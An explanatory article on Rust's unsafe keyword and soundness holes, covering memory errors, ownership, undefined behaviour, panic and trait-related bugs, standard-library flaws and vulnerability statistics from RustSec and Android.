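# Unsafe code and soundness holes in memory-safe languages

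## Memory safety, undefined behaviour and soundness

Memory safety is the property that a program reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released, and that holds data of the expected type. C and C++ programs have this property only if their programmers make no mistakes. Languages such as Java and Python provide most of it automatically, with some loss of speed and of control over how data is laid out in memory. Rust, which companies now use in browsers, operating systems and network services, aims to avoid that loss. Its compiler checks most memory use before the program runs and rejects any program that fails these checks.

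Some correct code cannot pass the compiler's safety checks. Rust lets programmers mark such code with the keyword `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety themselves. Nearly every Rust program depends on unsafe code, because the standard library contains a lot of it. A mistake in unsafe code or in the compiler can let ordinary Rust code corrupt memory. Programmers call such a mistake a soundness hole.

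### Memory errors

The classic memory error is the buffer overflow. For example, a C program might reserve 16 bytes for a user name and copy in whatever the user types. A 24-byte name fills the buffer and overwrites the eight bytes after it. If those bytes hold the address where the current function will return, the user can choose which instructions the processor runs after that function. Reading past the end of a buffer can also expose private data. In the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, servers running the OpenSSL library answered a malformed request with up to 64 kilobytes of their own memory, which could include private keys.

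A use after free happens when a program frees memory and then keeps using it. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four lines of C++. The program creates a vector (an array that can grow), takes a pointer to its second element, and appends a third. If the vector's buffer is full, the append allocates a larger buffer, copies the elements over and frees the old one, so the pointer now points to freed memory. The last line reads through that pointer. An attacker who can get other data placed at the old address controls what this line reads. The append looks harmless, and in a real program it may be several function calls away from the pointer.

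A data race occurs when two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes. If one thread reads an element of a vector while another appends to the vector, the append can free the buffer during the read. Java and Go rule out use after free with garbage collection, which frees memory only once the program can no longer reach it. Both still permit data races, as Jung and colleagues point out.

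Exploits of such errors typically give attackers complete control of the machine, according to *Project Zero*, a work plan for 2026 from the Rust Project, which develops the language. Heartbleed, one of the plan's examples, leaked data instead. The plan also cites studies at Microsoft and elsewhere that trace 70% of vulnerabilities to memory errors. The share varies between codebases. Jung and colleagues give the 70% figure for vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes, and Microsoft has a great deal of C and C++. On Android, where Google has concentrated on preventing memory errors in new code, Vander Stoep (2025) reported a share below 20% for the first time.

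### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust prevents use after free without a garbage collector. Under the basic rules in the Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*, every value has exactly one owner at a time, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope, usually at the end of the block that declares the owner.

Strings show why each value in Rust can have only one owner. A string variable holds a pointer to the text, a length and a capacity. Assigning it to a second variable copies those three numbers but not the text. If both variables stayed valid, the program would free the text twice, which can corrupt memory. Rust therefore treats the assignment as a move, which passes ownership to the second variable, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first.

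Moving a value into every function that wants to look at it would be tiresome. Rust therefore has references, which give access to a value without owning it, and programmers call the creation of one borrowing. A shared reference, written `&T` for a value of type `T`, normally allows only reading, and any number of them may exist at once. A mutable reference, `&mut T`, allows writing, and nothing else may touch the data while it is in use. The stretch of the program during which a reference may be used is its lifetime. The part of the compiler that enforces all this is the borrow checker, and it rejects the following program:

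```rust
fn main() {
    let mut scores = vec![70, 85, 90];
    let last = &scores[2];
    scores.push(95);
    println!("{last}");
}
```

This code has the same bug as the C++ example. `last` points at the third element, and `push` may move all the elements to a new buffer, in which case the final line would read freed memory. *References and Borrowing*, from Brown University's edition of the official Rust textbook, explains the rejection in terms of permissions. Creating `last` suspends the permission to write to `scores` until the final use of `last`, and `push` needs that permission. If the `println!` comes before the `push`, the lifetime of `last` ends before the append and the program compiles. The same rule prevents the data race described above, since the appending thread would need a mutable reference while the reading thread held a shared one.

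When one function calls another, the compiler relies on the called function's signature, which states what the function takes and returns. If a function takes two references and returns one, its signature has to state which of the two the result may come from, so that the compiler can work out which data has to stay alive.

The borrow checker rejects some safe code. For example, it is safe to create mutable references to the left and right halves of an array, because the halves do not overlap, but the checker treats this as borrowing the same array twice. The standard library provides `split_at_mut` for this purpose, and Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* shows that nobody can write that function without the `unsafe` keyword.

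### Undefined behaviour

If a Rust program performs an operation that the language forbids, its behaviour is undefined, which means the language places no limit on what the compiled program does. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* lists data races, access through a dangling pointer (one to memory no longer allocated), changing data behind a live shared reference (with an exception for types built on `UnsafeCell`), and calling a function with the wrong calling convention. It also lists merely producing an invalid value, such as a Boolean whose byte is neither 0 nor 1.

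That last item shows why undefined behaviour is worse than a wrong answer. Compilers optimise on the assumption that forbidden operations never happen. Take a type with four possible variants, stored as the numbers 0 to 3. The compiler may turn a four-way branch into a table of four code addresses and use the number to pick which one to jump to. It can leave out the check that the number is below four, since no other value is legal. If faulty code has stored a 9 there, the program reads past the end of the table and jumps to whatever it finds, as if it were a code address. A later check might catch an ordinary wrong answer, but here the compiler may have removed that check as unnecessary. The outcome can also change with the compiler version or optimisation level, so a program with undefined behaviour may pass every test its authors run.

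If a Rust program calls a C function that has undefined behaviour under the rules of C, the Rust Project counts the whole program as affected, including the Rust parts. The Project also warns that its list of undefined behaviour is incomplete and may grow or shrink, that Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do, and that the exact rules on overlapping pointers are undecided. The legality of some unusual unsafe code is therefore still unsettled.

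### What the unsafe keyword permits

Code outside `unsafe` is safe code, and the compiler is meant to check it in full. The keyword unlocks a fixed set of further operations. The Rust Project's *Unsafety* and a newer Rust Project version of the same chapter between them give these:

- dereferencing a raw pointer, that is, following a bare address that the borrow checker does not track;
- reading or writing a mutable global variable, or one that foreign code defines, unless its declaration marks it as safe;
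- reading a field of a union, a type whose fields all occupy the same memory;
- calling an unsafe function, a class that includes most foreign functions;
- calling a function that needs special processor features from code that does not have them enabled;
- implementing an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of methods that a type undertakes to provide, and an unsafe trait adds conditions the compiler cannot check);
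- declaring a block of foreign functions;
- applying an unsafe attribute, for example the one that fixes the name under which other languages find a function.

The textbook's often-repeated "five superpowers" leave out the processor features, the foreign blocks and the attributes.

All other checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block. The compiler checks types, the borrow checker examines every reference, and ordinary indexing with square brackets compares the index with the length. Raw pointers are the usual way around the borrowing rules. Safe code can create them freely, even two writable ones to the same number, and only dereferencing them requires the `unsafe` keyword.

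The Rust Project's *The unsafe keyword* describes the two uses of `unsafe` as creating and discharging an obligation to prove something. Writing `unsafe fn` creates an obligation because the function has conditions that every caller must meet. The programmer discharges it by writing an `unsafe` block around the call, which asserts that the conditions hold.

Those documented conditions are the function's safety contract. The Rust Project's *Keyword unsafe* gives the example of `Vec::set_len`, which overwrites a vector's record of its own length. Its contract requires that the new length not exceed the vector's capacity and that every element up to the new length already hold initialised data. Both requirements are written in English in a comment. The compiler does not check them, so a caller who writes `unsafe` and ignores them gets no error. Safety therefore depends heavily on the quality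 of these comments. A Rust Project goal for 2026 includes a review of those in the standard library, on the grounds that people still reason about code safety in different ways.

### Soundness

Undefined behaviour occurs in a particular run of a program, but a library must be judged against every program that could use it, including those not yet written. Its interface is sound if no program written only in safe code can cause undefined behaviour through it. This must hold even if the caller passes absurd arguments, panics (stops with a controlled error) halfway through, or supplies trait implementations that deliberately misbehave.

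The following function reads one number from an array:

```rust
fn read_at(items: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *items.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

`get_unchecked` does not check the index against the length, so its caller must ensure that the index is within bounds. `read_at` passes on whatever index it receives. Because `read_at` is not marked `unsafe`, any safe code can call it, and `read_at(&[1, 2, 3], 5000)` compiles and reads memory outside the array. `read_at` is therefore unsound. It would still be unsound if only one program used it and every call in that program was within bounds. That program would have no undefined behaviour, but soundness depends on every call that safe code could make, not only the calls that exist.

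The author can repair the function in two ways. One is to declare it as `unsafe fn read_at` and document the contract that `i` must be less than `items.len()`. The machine code need not change, but the call with 5000 no longer compiles unless somebody wraps it in `unsafe` and so takes responsibility for the index. The other is to keep the function safe and have it check the index, panicking if it is too large. This adds one comparison per call.

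An unsound function is a defect even if nobody misuses it, because soundness limits how much code a reviewer has to check for memory errors. If all libraries are sound, the reviewer can skip the safe code that uses them, which is most of the code. With even one unsound function, the reviewer has to find every call to it and check those calls again after every change. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* let programmers break most rules for a good enough reason, but allow no exceptions to the rule against unsound code.

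Under this strict definition, a hole that only a contrived program could reach counts as unsound just like one that a web request can reach, which is why people disagree about whether every unsound interface deserves a vulnerability report. *Pre-RFC: Rust Safety Standard*, a draft on the Rust developers' forum, also objects that the definition gives programmers no practical help in deciding which functions to mark as unsafe.

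### What safe code depends on

Jung and colleagues describe a proof, for a mathematical model of Rust, that a program is safe if its only unsafe blocks are in libraries that someone has verified against their safety contracts. Real programs rarely meet that condition, and they also depend on several things outside the model.

The compiler's own checks can be faulty. The Rust Project acknowledges in *Project Zero* that the type system has known bugs through which safe code can cause undefined behaviour, and a published crate, cve-rs, exploits one of them to corrupt memory without the `unsafe` keyword. The Project calls these bugs obscure, says they have rarely if ever affected production systems, and wants to fix every known one. The code generator, usually LLVM, then turns the checked program into machine code, and a mistranslation there can break a program whose source is correct.

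The vectors, locks and threads in Rust's standard library all contain unsafe code, as do many of the crates (Rust packages) that programmers download. Jung and colleagues argue that building such features into the language, as Python does with lists, is no safer than writing them in unsafe Rust, because the built-in versions are themselves written in C or C++.

A Rust program that calls a C library depends on that library having no memory errors. It also depends on the Rust declaration of each C function matching the C definition, which the compiler cannot verify.

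The last case involves the operating system. On Linux, the file `/proc/self/mem` gives a process access to its own memory. Rust treats writing to files as safe, so safe code can use this file to overwrite any of its own writable variables. The Rust Project does not regard this as a hole. Its guarantee covers only what a program does itself, and it classes the file as an outside entity, like a debugger or a person with physical access to the hardware, even when the program is directing that entity. This distinction is convenient, but the alternative would be to mark opening or writing files as unsafe, and so many programs would then need the keyword that it would no longer mean much. For anyone who needs protection against this route, the Project suggests sandboxing, which restricts the operating system services a process can use.

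### Correctness and malice

A memory-safe program can still be wrong. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* includes deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and revealing the randomised addresses of a program's data, even though those addresses are useful to attackers. Logic errors are not considered unsafe either. For example, a Rust hash table requires equal keys to have equal hashes. A key type that breaks this rule may cause failed lookups, panics or an endless loop, but a later version of the chapter rules out undefined behaviour.

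Memory safety also does not prevent deliberate harm. A crate without any `unsafe` can delete a user's files or send passwords to a stranger through ordinary calls to safe functions. Soundness does limit how such code can do harm. If everything in the chain above works, hostile safe code can act only through the functions it calls and the data it can legitimately reach, and a patient reader can find those calls in the source. With a soundness hole, the code can also overwrite variables that another part of the program keeps private, or redirect the processor, with no call in its source that openly does either.

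## Unsafe blocks and the code around them

A reviewer looking for soundness holes in a library can search it for the word `unsafe` and read each block. The search finds the operations that the compiler leaves the programmer to check, but often not the mistake, because whether an operation is legal depends on values that safe code computed earlier.

*Working with Unsafe*, a chapter of the Rust Project's handbook on unsafe code, shows how changing one character of safe code can make a function unsound. The function tests `idx < arr.len()` and then reads element `idx` of the array in an unsafe block, without a further check. It is sound as written, but if somebody changes `<` to `<=`, an index equal to the length passes the test and the unchanged unsafe block reads one element past the end of the array.

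There the test and the read sit on neighbouring lines. In a data structure they can be far apart.

### The module as the unit of review

The following type is a simplified growable array of numbers:

```rust
pub struct Numbers {
    ptr: *mut i32, // start of the buffer
    cap: usize,    // how many numbers fit in it
    len: usize,    // how many it holds now
}

impl Numbers {
    pub fn last(&self) -> Option<i32> {
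        if self.len == 0 {
            return None;
        }
        unsafe { Some(*self.ptr.add(self.len - 1)) }
    }

    pub fn grow_by_two(&mut self) {
        self.len += 2;
    }
}
```

The unsafe block in `last` is correct as long as `ptr` points to a buffer with room for `cap` numbers and the first `len` of them are initialised. This condition is an invariant, meaning that every method may rely on it and must preserve it. `grow_by_two` breaks it with an ordinary addition that the compiler accepts. If the buffer has room for four numbers and holds four, `len` becomes 6 and `last` reads position 5, beyond the buffer's end at position 3. This happens even though `last` has not changed and may be hundreds of lines away from `grow_by_two`.

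In *The Scope of Unsafe*, Jung (2016) adds the same faulty method to a vector and names it `evil`. The method would do no harm if the vector had no unsafe code, but Jung thinks this observation is useless in practice for deciding which code is to blame. The way to fix the vector is to delete `evil`, and nobody would consider rewriting everything else to tolerate a wrong length. To show what the compiler misses, Jung defines another type with the same three fields and the same method, but no unsafe code. There the method is harmless, because nothing ever follows the pointer. The compiler treats the two types alike because the invariant appears nowhere in the code it checks. According to Jung, even academic researchers had claimed that checking only the functions that contain unsafe code was enough to find bugs in such types.

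Bookkeeping errors of this kind have occurred in the standard library. GTS3, a security lab at Georgia Tech, built a working exploit for one in `VecDeque`, a queue that can grow at both ends. The queue's `reserve` method, which makes room for more elements, compared a length with the wrong one of the queue's two capacities. Comparing two integers is a safe operation, but this mistake caused a write outside the buffer.

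Privacy keeps this problem from spreading through the whole program. The fields of `Numbers` are not marked `pub`, so only the module that defines the type, and any modules nested inside it, can use them. (A module is a named section of a crate's source code, often one file.) The compiler rejects `numbers.len += 2` anywhere else. To decide whether `last` is sound, a reviewer therefore has to read the whole module, including the methods without `unsafe`, but no code outside it. Without private fields, Jung points out, the reviewer would have to read the entire program.

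A faulty method does not necessarily make its module unsound. *Working with Unsafe* gives the example of a private method, `make_room`, which adds one to `cap` without allocating memory. The next append could write past the end of the buffer. No outside program can trigger this error as long as nothing else in the module calls `make_room`, but marking the method `pub` would create a soundness hole.

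Making unsafe blocks smaller does not help much. The draft safety standard in *Pre-RFC* recommends confining unsafe code to the smallest scope necessary, but a reply on the forum disputes this. A function may break an invariant early, perform several unsafe operations and restore the invariant only at the end. If each operation has its own block, the lines between the blocks look like ordinary safe code, even though the function's safety depends on those lines.

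### Panics halfway through an operation

Breaking an invariant for a few lines is fine if the function always reaches the line that restores it, but a panic can prevent that. By default, a panicking Rust program unwinds, which means it leaves the current function, then its caller, and so on, freeing the values each one owns. Other code may catch the panic and continue, but even if none does, the program still runs the clean-up code of every value it frees.

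The function below replaces a value with the result of applying a caller's function to it:

```rust
pub fn replace_with<T>(slot: &mut T, f: impl FnOnce(T) -> T) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);
        let new = f(old);
        std::ptr::write(slot, new);
    }
}
```

`ptr::read` copies the bytes of the value but leaves the original in place, so `slot` and `old` briefly own the same data. Normally this does no damage. `f` uses up `old`, and `ptr::write` then overwrites the slot without freeing what was there. But a caller can write this in safe code:

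```rust
let mut name = String::from("Ada");
replace_with(&mut name, |_old| panic!());
```

The function passed in takes ownership of the string and panics. Unwinding frees the string's text, and `ptr::write` never runs. `name` still points to the same text, so unwinding out of the calling function frees it again. RustSec's *Advisories in category 'memory-corruption'*, a list from the main database of vulnerabilities in Rust crates, includes the same fault in the crate `through`, along with double frees on panic in `slice-deque`, `insert_many`, `glsl-layout` and several others.

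Early versions of the standard library had a similar hole in `BinaryHeap`, a collection that gives quick access to its largest element. The bug's entry in AMD's list of patched vulnerabilities describes each step. A program calls the safe method `push`. To find the new element's place, the heap lifts it out, leaving zeroed memory in the gap, and compares it with other elements using the element type's comparison function. The user of the heap may have written that function, and it may panic. If it does, the heap never puts the element back. When the program later frees the heap, it treats the zeroes as a value of the element type and runs that type's clean-up code on them, which is undefined behaviour for any type that cannot legally consist of zeroes. Rust 1.2.0 fixed this in 2015.

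A caller can also abandon an operation without any panic. *Bugs You'll Probably Only Have in Rust* (2017) describes an early design of `drain`, which hands out the elements of a collection one by one and leaves it empty. `drain` returned an object that borrowed the collection, so no other code could use the collection in the meantime, and the object's clean-up code corrected the collection's records at the end. However, safe code can make an object unreachable without running its clean-up code, for example by having two reference-counted objects point at each other. The borrow then ended, and the collection could be used again while its records were wrong. The developers fixed this by making `drain` record the collection as empty before handing out any elements. If the clean-up never happens, the program loses some elements and leaks their memory, which is allowed. The same approach prevents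 many panic bugs. The programmer puts the data into a valid state before running any of the caller's code, even if that state is a poor one.

### Trait implementations that break their promises

The comparison function in a heap can do worse things than panic, such as giving inconsistent answers. Many library functions accept any type that implements a certain trait, and the documentation of the trait says how an implementation should behave. For an ordinary safe trait, nothing enforces that. The following function relies on it anyway:

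```rust
pub fn gather(items: impl ExactSizeIterator<Item = u8>) -> Vec<u8> {
    let n = items.len();
    let mut out: Vec<u8> = Vec::with_capacity(n);
    for (i, byte) in items.enumerate() {
        unsafe { out.as_mut_ptr().add(i).write(byte) };
    }
    unsafe { out.set_len(n) };
    out
}
```

An iterator produces a series of values, and an `ExactSizeIterator` also reports how many are left. `gather` reserves that much space and writes the values without further checks. If an iterator reports 2 and then produces 1,000 bytes, the function writes 998 of them outside the reserved space. If it reports 1,000 and produces 2, the function returns a vector with 998 bytes that were never written. The iterator contains no `unsafe` code, so the hole is in `gather`. RustSec records this mistake in `stackvector`, whose `extend` method could write out of bounds if an iterator gave a wrong estimate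 of its length.

Unsafe code has to trust some safe code. For example, it has to assume that the standard library reports the correct length of an array. *Working with Unsafe* says that unsafe code may rely on particular safe code, which the programmer can read, but not on generic safe code that a future caller will supply. `gather` could compare `i` with the capacity before each write and set the length to the number of bytes it wrote. Alternatively, it could require an unsafe trait, so that whoever implements the trait has to write `unsafe` and takes responsibility for the count.

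The standard library has also broken this rule. Rust's `Error` trait has a method, `type_id`, that identifies the concrete type of an error. Library code uses the result to decide whether it may convert a general error reference into a reference to a particular type. Rust 1.34.0 made the method part of the stable interface, which let programmers replace it with their own version. Suppose a one-byte error type returns the identifier of a type that contains a string. A safe conversion call finds a match and returns a reference to the type with the string, although the memory holds only a one-byte value. When the program prints the string, it reads neighbouring memory as a pointer and a length, then follows the pointer. CVELogic, a vulnerability database, lists versions before 1.34.2 as affected. The Rust developers withdrew the method from the stable interface in 1.34.2.

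If a C++ programmer passes a broken comparison function to a sorting routine, hardly anyone would call the result a library bug. The programmer has broken the rules and is responsible for the consequences. In Rust, the author of the unsafe code is responsible instead. *Bugs You'll Probably Only Have in Rust* remarks that C++ does not really have problems of misplaced trust, because it makes little attempt to separate safe operations from unsafe ones.

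### False promises in declarations

Some soundness holes are in lines that never run. Rust has two traits without any methods that control what threads may do with a type. `Send` means that a value may move to another thread, and `Sync` means that several threads may use shared references to it at the same time. The compiler works both out from a type's fields: if every field is `Send`, so is the whole. It never assumes either for a raw pointer, so the author of a type that contains one has to make the promise by hand:

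```rust
pub struct Parcel<T> {
    ptr: *mut T,
}

unsafe impl<T> Send for Parcel<T> {}
```

This declares that a `Parcel` can safely move between threads whatever it contains, which is false if it contains an `Rc`. An `Rc` is a shared pointer that counts its copies and frees the data when the count reaches zero, but it updates the count without coordinating with other threads. The compiler rejects code that sends a bare `Rc` to another thread, but accepts it if the `Rc` is inside a `Parcel`. Suppose two threads hold one copy each, so the count is 2, and both make another copy at the same moment. Each reads 2 and writes 3, although there are now four copies. When three of them have been dropped, the count is zero and the program frees the data while the fourth copy still points to it.

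The fix is to write `unsafe impl<T: Send> Send for Parcel<T> {}`, which limits the promise to contents that can themselves be sent between threads. Programmers often forget this condition. RustSec has more than thirty advisories dated January 2021 whose one-line descriptions mention a faulty `Send` or `Sync` promise or a type that lacks one of the two traits. The number is high mainly because a scanner called Rudra had just searched the whole registry for this pattern.

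The promise can also be false when nobody has written it. In 2017 Jung found that `MutexGuard` in the standard library was `Sync` when it should not have been. A mutex is a lock around some data, and the thread holding the lock reaches that data through the guard. The guard's fields were all `Sync`, so the compiler concluded that the guard was too. But threads that share a guard also share the data behind it, including data that only one thread at a time may use, such as a cell type, which allows changes through shared references. The error was a missing line, so a reviewer reading only the unsafe blocks would not have seen it. *Bugs You'll Probably Only Have in Rust* notes that the line belonged right beside one that dealt with `Send`, which the developers had added two years earlier.

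Function signatures can contain false promises as well:

```rust
fn borrow<'a>(p: *const u32) -> &'a u32 {
    unsafe { &*p }
}
```

The `'a` stands for a lifetime, and because it appears in no argument's type, the caller may choose any lifetime. The borrow checker accepts the signature and lets the reference outlive the number. In the 2017 article, a program that uses such a function stores a 7, keeps the reference after the 7 goes out of scope, and prints 2384275376.

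### Uninitialised memory

When a program reserves memory, the memory usually still contains whatever was there before. Clearing it takes time, so authors of fast code like to skip that step:

```rust
pub fn read_block(src: &mut impl std::io::Read, n: usize) -> Vec<u8> {
    let mut buf: Vec<u8> = Vec::with_capacity(n);
    unsafe { buf.set_len(n) };
    let _ = src.read(&mut buf);
    buf
}
```

The call to `set_len` breaks its safety contract because nobody has written the elements yet. The author expects `read` to fill the buffer straight away, but `read` may deliver fewer bytes than the buffer can hold. If `n` is 4,096 and the source has 10 bytes left, the caller receives 4,086 unwritten bytes, which may include fragments of a password the program handled earlier. The standard library once had a similar leak. According to CVELogic, printing an iterator over an empty `VecDeque` for debugging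 could write uninitialised memory to a log until Rust 1.30.0 fixed it.

Reading uninitialised memory can do worse than leak old data. The compiler may assume that an uninitialised byte has a different value each time the program reads it. A program can therefore confirm that the byte is less than 10, use it as an index into a table of ten entries, and still read outside the table.

A panic makes the fault worse still. RustSec describes a function in the `telemetry` crate that creates a vector of a given size filled with copies of one value. If copying panics partway through, unwinding may free elements that the function never wrote. With a vector of strings, the program would then treat leftover bytes as a pointer and ask the memory allocator to free whatever they point to. The function can avoid this by writing each element before raising the vector's length to include it, so that the length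 covers only finished elements if copying panics.

### The 2026 findings in the standard library

All these faults have been public knowledge for years, yet Rust's standard library still contains them, even though it gets more expert attention than almost any other Rust code. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory-safety bugs in both `std` and `core`, the part of the library that works without an operating system. Some of these bugs let a program written entirely in safe code cause undefined behaviour. The lab used Hyenas, the research version of Microsoft's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, code-named MDASH.

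Bae sorts the bugs into three patterns, in which unsafe code wrongly relies on other code not to panic, on user-supplied implementations to be correct, or on the library's assumptions about the underlying system.

The `BinaryHeap` and `type_id` holes are older examples of the patterns involving panics and user-supplied implementations. RustSec's memory-corruption list has eleven entries for the standard library up to March 2024. Four mention panics. Another is a buffer overflow in `read_to_end`, which relied on the byte count returned by a user's `read` method without checking it. Four concern `Zip`, which steps through two iterators in parallel and skips some checks for speed. Bae had compiled a public list of such flaws, *Rust CVE* (2021), five years before the FORGE report.

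Bae concludes that the familiar patterns are still difficult and that bugs at the boundary with the system can only now be tackled. The findings come from one library and one search, so they do not show how often a typical crate fails. They are stronger evidence that experience and review do not eliminate these faults, since the library's maintainers had been fixing panic bugs since 2015 and the handbook for unsafe code covers panic safety as a separate topic. Bae still considers Rust's standard worth keeping, though hard to meet. There is good reason to agree, because without the rule that safe callers can never be at fault, most of these bugs would count as misuse and nobody would fix them.

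### Does the keyword confine the risk?

Supporters of Rust's design often argue that a team can rule out memory errors by reviewing a small part of its program with great care. Their reasoning is roughly that every operation the compiler cannot check is marked `unsafe`, that marked code is rare, and that a reviewer can judge a marked piece of code by reading it.

The growable array is a counterexample to the claim that a reviewer can judge marked code by reading it alone, because nothing in the unsafe block of `last` shows whether the block is correct. The claim that unsafe code is rare is also less reassuring, because reviewers must check the whole of any module that contains it, and a module of 2,000 lines may have only ten inside unsafe blocks. Some libraries also contain a lot of unsafe code. Oxide (2026), a server manufacturer, says that its map library iddqd has a fair amount under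 its safe interface, and the software that manages its machines depends on that library.

The reply is that private fields restore a boundary. That boundary is wider than the unsafe block, but the compiler enforces it, and C has nothing as strong. I find this largely convincing for data at rest.

 

Privacy controls which code can change the fields, but it has no effect on what happens while the module is running a caller's code, which is when the panic and trait bugs occur. The reviewer of `replace_with` can find its fault without leaving the module, but has to imagine every function that a caller might pass in. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024) similarly notes that the community's standard advice is to keep unsafe code small, document it well and hide it behind a safe interface, yet mistakes in those interfaces have been a significant source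 of bugs and vulnerabilities.

Sometimes even a module is too small a unit to check for soundness. The crate `os_socketaddr` relied on the standard library laying out network addresses in memory in a particular way, which was never guaranteed, so RustSec lists the crate as unsound. A valid change inside the standard library could make such an assumption cause memory corruption, and reviewing the crate's source alone would not show whether that had happened.

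Rust's developers are debating whether to allow fields themselves to be marked unsafe. If `len` were an unsafe field, `self.len += 2` would not compile outside an unsafe block, and a search for the keyword would find the faulty line in `grow_by_two`. Some people strongly oppose the idea on the developers' forum, Rust Internals, where a thread titled "Private unsafe fields are a poorly motivated feature" had 184 replies by February 2026. In the title of another thread, from July, the poster objects that such fields cannot define a correct moment to check their conditions. The objection has some merit, because a method that appends an element has to write the element and update the length in separate steps, and the invariant need only hold after both.

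## How common unsafe code is and how often it fails

About one in five published Rust crates contains the `unsafe` keyword. The newest count of the whole registry is the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, which used the Foundation's own analysis tool, Painter. In May 2024, the registry held about 145,000 crates, of which about 127,000 contained significant code. Among those, 24,362 (19.11%) used the keyword, and 34.35% of crates directly called a function in another crate that uses it.

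The second figure is only a rough guide to indirect dependence. Some of those calls may never reach the other crate's unsafe code, and the figure leaves out crates that reach unsafe code through a chain of two or more others.

Programmers often do not know that they depend on unsafe code. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) points out that searching a project's source for the `unsafe` keyword misses its dependencies, which Rust's build tool downloads automatically. A safe function that wraps unsafe code also looks like any other function to its caller. The paper bases its estimate of the risk on an older academic count, in which 29% of libraries used unsafe code directly and around 50% contained some once their dependencies were included. The Rust Foundation's later figure of 19% covers a different set of crates, so the drop from 29% does not show that programmers have become more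 careful. The Foundation's figure would be 17% if measured against all 145,000 crates.

Most of the unsafe code that the Foundation counted calls libraries written in other languages, such as C. The crate with the most uses of `unsafe` is `windows`, which lets Rust programs call functions of Microsoft's operating system. In *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?*, Reid summarises a 2020 academic study with similar results: almost 90% of unsafe blocks and functions need the keyword because they call an unsafe function, and only 7% of crates dereference a raw pointer.

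The share of crates that contain unsafe code does not show how much each one has. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had 13,365 unsafe blocks in the Rust version its developers were preparing in May 2026. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), written by an AI system, attributes two-thirds of them to performance, the earlier version in the language Zig, and the boundary with foreign code, and concludes that most could be removed. The developers of Tock, an operating system for small devices, have limited unsafe code more strictly. According to *Tock* (2026), their kernel grew considerably over a decade while the number of unsafe blocks stayed steady, and they forbid the keyword in some crates. In the crates that allow it, developers kept finding new uses for it, many of them hard to reason about and to remove.

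The share of crates with a soundness hole is harder to establish. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes a scanner that went through more than 100,000 crates in two days and raised too many alarms for anyone to check. In a random sample of about 10,000 crates, the researchers confirmed 114 bugs in 83 crates (0.8%) by running the code in Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour. If a fifth of the sampled crates use `unsafe`, as in the registry at large, roughly 4% of the crates that use it had a confirmed bug. The true share must be higher, since a scanner finds only the patterns it looks for. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), which inspected fewer crates more closely, reports far more bugs per crate, with 213 instances of undefined behaviour in 19 crates.

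### What counts as a vulnerability

Comparing Rust and C by their CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, is misleading because the two communities have different ideas of what a library is responsible for.

The C function `memcpy(dst, src, n)` copies `n` bytes from one buffer to another without checking the size of either. If a program passes too large an `n`, the vulnerability is in that program, and nobody files a report against the C library. A Rust crate that offered the same function as safe could receive an advisory even if no program had ever misused it. C libraries usually get a CVE only if an attacker can trigger the error through realistic use, such as by supplying a malformed image. Under Rust's rule, almost every C library would need an advisory, because almost every one has a function that uses a pointer without checking that it is valid.

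RustSec tries to distinguish soundness issues from vulnerabilities. Its *Create an Advisory* explains that the database records vulnerabilities and also tracks soundness issues "as informational advisories", whether or not they are vulnerabilities. The documentation in RustSec's software describes informational advisories as no immediate threat, but something users should know about. All five entries from 21 and 22 October 2025 in RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'soundness'* are labelled informational.

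Older RustSec entries are classified less consistently. The advisories for the crates `multiqueue` and `multiqueue2` have the same one-line description, about queues that let data reach threads it should not. RustSec lists the first as a high-severity vulnerability and the second as a medium-severity unsoundness, so a count of Rust vulnerabilities would include the first but might leave out the second. RustSec also lists errors in code that is not written in Rust, such as an integer overflow in a C library that the `brotli-sys` crate bundles.

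C projects also differ from one another. The Linux kernel's developers assign CVEs very freely, and published 481 between 1 and 24 July 2026. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) used a language model to sort all of them and found none that looked like an industry-wide emergency, though some less common setups were at risk. *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gathered 186 bug reports from several sources, including every Rust CVE that existed at the time. The kernel's July count is more than twice that total, which reflects the kernel's size and how freely its developers assign CVEs at least as much as its language.

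### Android

The comparison is fairer if one organisation looks for vulnerabilities in both languages, as Google does for Android. Vander Stoep compares memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code. By November 2025, Google had found one potential vulnerability in the Android platform's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a density of 0.2. The historical density for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000.

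At face value, the ratio is 5,000 to 1, although Vander Stoep claims only a reduction of more than 1,000 times. A rate based on a single vulnerability is uncertain. If vulnerabilities occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average, given a count of one, runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Over 5 million lines, that is a density of 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

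A more serious objection is that the Rust code is newer. Researchers and attackers have had many years to search Android's C and C++ code, while Google wrote little Rust for Android before 2023, so some vulnerabilities in the Rust code have probably not been found yet. But even if Google has found only one in a hundred of them, the density would be 20, still 50 times lower than for C and C++. Differences in skill are also unlikely to explain the gap, because many of Google's Android developers write both languages. It is harder to rule out that teams chose Rust for components that were easier to get right.

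About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines had vulnerabilities as often as C and C++ code does, they would contain around 200. Vander Stoep concludes that a line of unsafe Rust is much less dangerous than a line of C. Nobody knows exactly why, but Vander Stoep suggests that the causes are the compiler checks that still apply inside unsafe blocks, the boundary that private fields provide, and the extra care that reviewers take with these blocks. The 4% excludes the safe code that those blocks rely on. Errors in that code could also have caused vulnerabilities, which makes the low count more impressive.

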